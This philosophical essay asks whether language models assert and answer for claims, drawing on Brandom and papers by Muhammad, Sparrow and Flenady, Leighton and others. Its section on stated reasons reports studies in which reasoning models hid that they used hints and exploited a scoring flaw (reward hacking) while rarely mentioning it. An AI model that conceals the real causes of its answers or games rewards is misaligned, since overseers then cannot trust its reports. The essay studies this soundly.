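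A language model produces text one piece at a time, and at each step the software feeds it everything written so far. During a conversation, the transcript therefore works as a record of the score, which is what each speaker is committed and entitled to. The conversation normally doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, so they hold no record of it afterward.

| | Later in the same conversation | In a new conversation |
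|---|---|---|
| What the model can draw on | Its training and the transcript | Its training and any notes the software has saved |
| Its claim about the pesto | It can defend the claim or take it back | It may repeat the claim or deny it, with no sign that it has changed its mind |
| Its withdrawal | It can leave pesto off the menu | The withdrawal has no effect unless the software saved it |
| What the woman said about her guest | It can remind her | It can't, unless the software saved it |

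The same model may be telling another cook at the same moment that the same brand of pesto is safe, and nothing that happens in the first woman's kitchen will correct what it tells the second cook.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues measured inconsistency of this kind in "Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful" (2025). They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y was greater than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs of questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. The better models rarely contradicted themselves. Since neither conversation could influence the other, their consistency came from having the same training in both, rather than from one answer committing them to the other.

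### Two probes of one answer

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to a November 2025 exchange with Claude Sonnet. Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", and that they carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that governments should regulate AI companions rather than ban them.

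Muhammad's first probe changed the vocabulary by requiring the model to reconsider its answer using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". This resembles Brandom's discussion of "Boche", since loaded words bring their own inferences. The model replied that these were serious concerns but that they only strengthened the case for regulation, since governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice loses much of its force if companies manipulate their users, and the model never revised that appeal. It also didn't explain why the comparison with social media still held.

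In the second probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. The model replied that this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims and would make a ban easier to defend. But it kept to phrases such as "if the data showed" and never stated outright that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise her commitments without fully revising its own.

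It is doubtful that the model should have gone further, because the studies were hypothetical and so gave it no evidence. If Karl had asked Rosa to suppose that a laboratory had found Prussian blue in her painting, she should have said that the painting would then not be by Vermeer, but she would have had no reason to say that it actually wasn't. Muhammad anticipates part of this reply, and objects to using caution to avoid taking on the commitment that would defeat the earlier one, not to caution in general. To distinguish the two, one would have to give the model findings that it had reason to believe.

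The first probe is also inconclusive, because it is consistent to think both that an industry exploits people and that regulation is the best remedy. Still, Muhammad is right that the model's answer should have included an argument for this and contained only a comparison.

The case consists of three answers from one model on one topic. Muhammad didn't repeat the prompts, although a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and didn't give the prompts to people for comparison. Many people would hedge in the same way. Muhammad replies that when a person hedges, others can remind her of what she said and make her revise it, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. This may well be true, but the prompts don't test it, because the exchange ended before Muhammad could see whether the model's later answers fit its revision.

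### What the critics think is missing

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that language models don't respond to norms of inference as norms. Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends the argument in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. A model's output may fit the patterns of good reasoning without the model following a rule. A parent who corrects a child treats the child as having undertaken a commitment, whereas developers who train a model adjust it to predict likely sequences of words. The article holds that later training on human feedback doesn't fundamentally change this.

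The article therefore classes a chatbot's statements as simulations of assertion. It considers whether a chatbot might speak on someone's behalf, as a press officer speaks for a minister, but finds that usually nobody stands behind what the chatbot says. It also rejects a comparison with small children who have only partly learned to assert things, on the grounds that models respond to a different kind of norm, which concerns which words go together. Sambrotta proposes the name "degenerate speech acts" for statements that have the form of an assertion although nobody has undertaken the commitment.

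This argument puts too much weight on how models learn. Sellars's toddler also begins with trained responses that fit a pattern, and she still comes to mean something by "red". Inferring from a model's training that it only tracks which words go together commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Because of the gerrymandering problem, no transcript could prove that a person follows norms of inference either. The best remaining difference between the toddler and the model is that her family treats her as answerable, and she learns to treat them the same way.

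*Asymmetric Communication* relies on this difference. It says that only the human beings in a conversation with a language model engage in normative activity: they alone enforce correctness and are accountable, and the model's output has only the standing they give it. The model lacks a position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and make it bear the consequences of losing its entitlements. No improvement in its abilities would give it that position, just as no amount of legal knowledge makes someone a judge.

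A person becomes a judge when others appoint her, so on this comparison people could also give a machine such a position. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could do so. Its claim that only people enforce correctness is also hard to accept as a description. A model that finds a mistake in an accountant's spreadsheet has corrected her, and she may then fix the mistake. A defender of the paper would answer that the correction counts only because she accepts it. But a colleague's correction would also have no standing if nobody ever recognised it, at least on Brandom's view that people create normative statuses by recognising one another.

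Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think that the missing condition is responsibility for one's word. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and a speaker is responsible for her assertions as she is for her other actions.
2. Machines can't be morally responsible for anything they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and what they produce isn't testimony.

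Someone who relies on a machine therefore needs a person to vouch for it. A hospital pharmacist who has checked a program's dosages for years can vouch for it, and her colleagues can then rely on the program because they rely on her. If a dosage turns out to be wrong, she has to give her reasons for having trusted the program, because she can't justify her recommendation by citing its output.

Sparrow and Flenady say that without such a person a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless". This seems too strong, since they agree with Brandom that a parrot's reliable squawk can be evidence that something red is nearby. Their better point is that a listener can reason from the fact that the parrot squawked, but the parrot has given her no claim she can adopt on its authority.

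They support the second step with an argument about bodies. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine her feeling remorse and can tell it from annoyance at having been caught. We do this by looking at her face and listening to her voice, and a machine that resembles a filing cabinet gives us no such evidence. They accept that this argument is controversial, and say that their conclusion follows from any view on which machines can't be responsible. But their conclusion also assumes that answering for a claim takes the same kind of responsibility as answering for a crime. A five-year-old girl can assert that there is no milk left, look again when her brother objects, and take it back. Few people would hold her fully responsible for her actions, yet she has clearly made a claim.

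### The case for participation

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think the design of language models fits Brandom's three-part account of how language works. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that represent each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjust that list using the other words in the text. This lets the model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". In Brandom's account, inference links whole sentences. Substitution explains the meaning of smaller expressions through what follows when a speaker replaces, for example, "Vermeer" with "the painter of *The Milkmaid*". Anaphora, the use of words such as "it" and "she" to refer to something already mentioned, lets speakers keep track of what they are discussing.

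They also find a normative element in training on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater will prefer. If r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, its error on one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, the loss is −ln σ(1) ≈ 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss would be about 1.31, so training pushes the reward model towards the rater's ranking. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

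The raters' judgements are normative, because they treat some answers as better than others, but the reward model receives only the ranking. A rater who prefers an answer because its argument is sound has the same effect on it as one who prefers the answer because it agrees with her. By contrast, when Jim took John outside to look at the tie, he showed John what was wrong with his claim, and John could have disputed the correction. Arai and Tsugawa make a reasonable case that inferentialism describes what language models learn better than a theory on which words stand for things, but this doesn't show that a model undertakes any commitments. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs mean nothing without intentions behind them, and they also deny that relations between concepts could supply the meaning.

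Other defenders focus more on what a model can do than on its design. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that the enormous complexity of neural networks doesn't exclude them from the space of reasons, and that any AI system that can exchange reasons with others belongs there. The point about complexity seems right, since people give reasons without understanding their own brains. But the paper doesn't help settle what exchanging reasons requires.

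Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (2025) divides that requirement into norm-sensitivity, the ability to track the norms of a language and adapt to them, and norm-responsibility, the ability to own one's commitments and be accountable for them. In Leighton's view, language models have a great deal of the first and none of the second, so they really participate in linguistic practice but are not responsible speakers. Wolfendale seems to hold a similar view, judging by the phrase of his that Belshaw quotes in the title *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*.

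Leighton's distinction explains why the two sides can disagree about the same transcript. The cook's first three checks mostly test sensitivity, while staying bound by a withdrawal is closer to responsibility. But "none" may understate how much responsibility a model has. A model that stops recommending pesto for the rest of a long conversation, and reminds the cook why when she forgets, has kept to its withdrawal for as long as it had any record of it.

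### Stated reasons and real causes

A model might pass every check and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its working mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

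In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Later work by the research organisation METR found a limit to this. "CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite 'Unfaithfulness'" (2025) tested models with hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The models then almost always revealed what they were doing. So written reasoning may be a poor guide to influences that a model can absorb without writing anything down, but a fairly good one to steps that it has to write down. All these models are at least a year old, and the exact rates may differ for current ones.

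Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with what happened inside the network. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. *Asymmetric Communication* also discusses a later experiment in which Lindsey inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activity and checked whether the model could report it. The model sometimes could, but very unreliably.

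People make similar mistakes about themselves. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit or the weave, and when the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

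If reasoning required reporting the true causes of one's judgements, these shoppers would fail too. An unfaithful explanation therefore counts against a language model only if the same standard applies to people, and the normative definition doesn't include that standard. It requires that a speaker be able to justify a claim, which is different from knowing where the claim came from. Carrying the 1 is a good justification for 95, however the network reached that answer.

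A fairer test for both people and models is to refute the stated reason and see what happens to the claim. If a model says that the answer is A because copper doesn't conduct electricity, someone can show it that copper does. A speaker whose reason mattered to her will give up the claim or look for other support. If the model produces a new argument for A every time one fails, and never loses confidence in A, its confidence doesn't depend on those arguments. People do this too, and their listeners eventually stop treating them as entitled to the claim. The hint experiments didn't include this step. However, someone who monitors a model for hidden aims needs to know what caused its answer, even if shoppers' explanations are also unreliable.

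### Whether people could make a model answerable

Brandom thinks that normative statuses depend on how people treat one another, but treating a model as a reasoner isn't enough to make it one. In 1386 a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed for killing a child. The court treated the sow as answerable, but she couldn't dispute the charge or learn what she had done wrong. Recognition also has to be mutual. In an example Sparrow and Flenady take from Brandom, a woman is a good chess player only if she is recognised as one by people whose judgement of chess she recognises. A model would likewise have to treat the cook as entitled to correct it, and give her objections more weight than those of someone who had never seen the label.

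Models already give and ask for reasons to some extent within a conversation, so the question is what would have to last after it ends. Memory can't be the whole answer. The retired magistrate forgets everything by the next day, but he is still bound by his decision about the house, because other people can show him the paper and he is the one who signed it.

It is less clear who is responsible for a claim when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. If the speaker is the conversation, it is over by the time anyone finds the mistake. If the speaker is the set of weights, it makes thousands of incompatible claims every hour to different people, and nobody could keep track of its commitments. A company could instead give each household one assistant, with a permanent record of what it had claimed and withdrawn. A user could hold this assistant to its claims, provided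 that it consulted the record before it spoke and that each new version of the model took over the old one's commitments, as a firm still owes its debts after all its staff have changed.

She would also need a way to hold the assistant responsible for what it said. Sparrow and Flenady doubt that a machine can be punished, because punishment involves suffering. But Brandom allows for sanctions that only change someone's status. The household could stop accepting the assistant's claims about allergies. Until it regained their trust, the assistant would have to read the label aloud or say that it wasn't entitled to an opinion. This would look more like a sanction than like recalibrating a thermometer if the assistant could contest it, for example by arguing that the manufacturer had changed the recipe, and if its objections sometimes succeeded.

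None of this would relieve the company of its own responsibility. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When he sued for the money, the airline argued, as the tribunal summarised it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.
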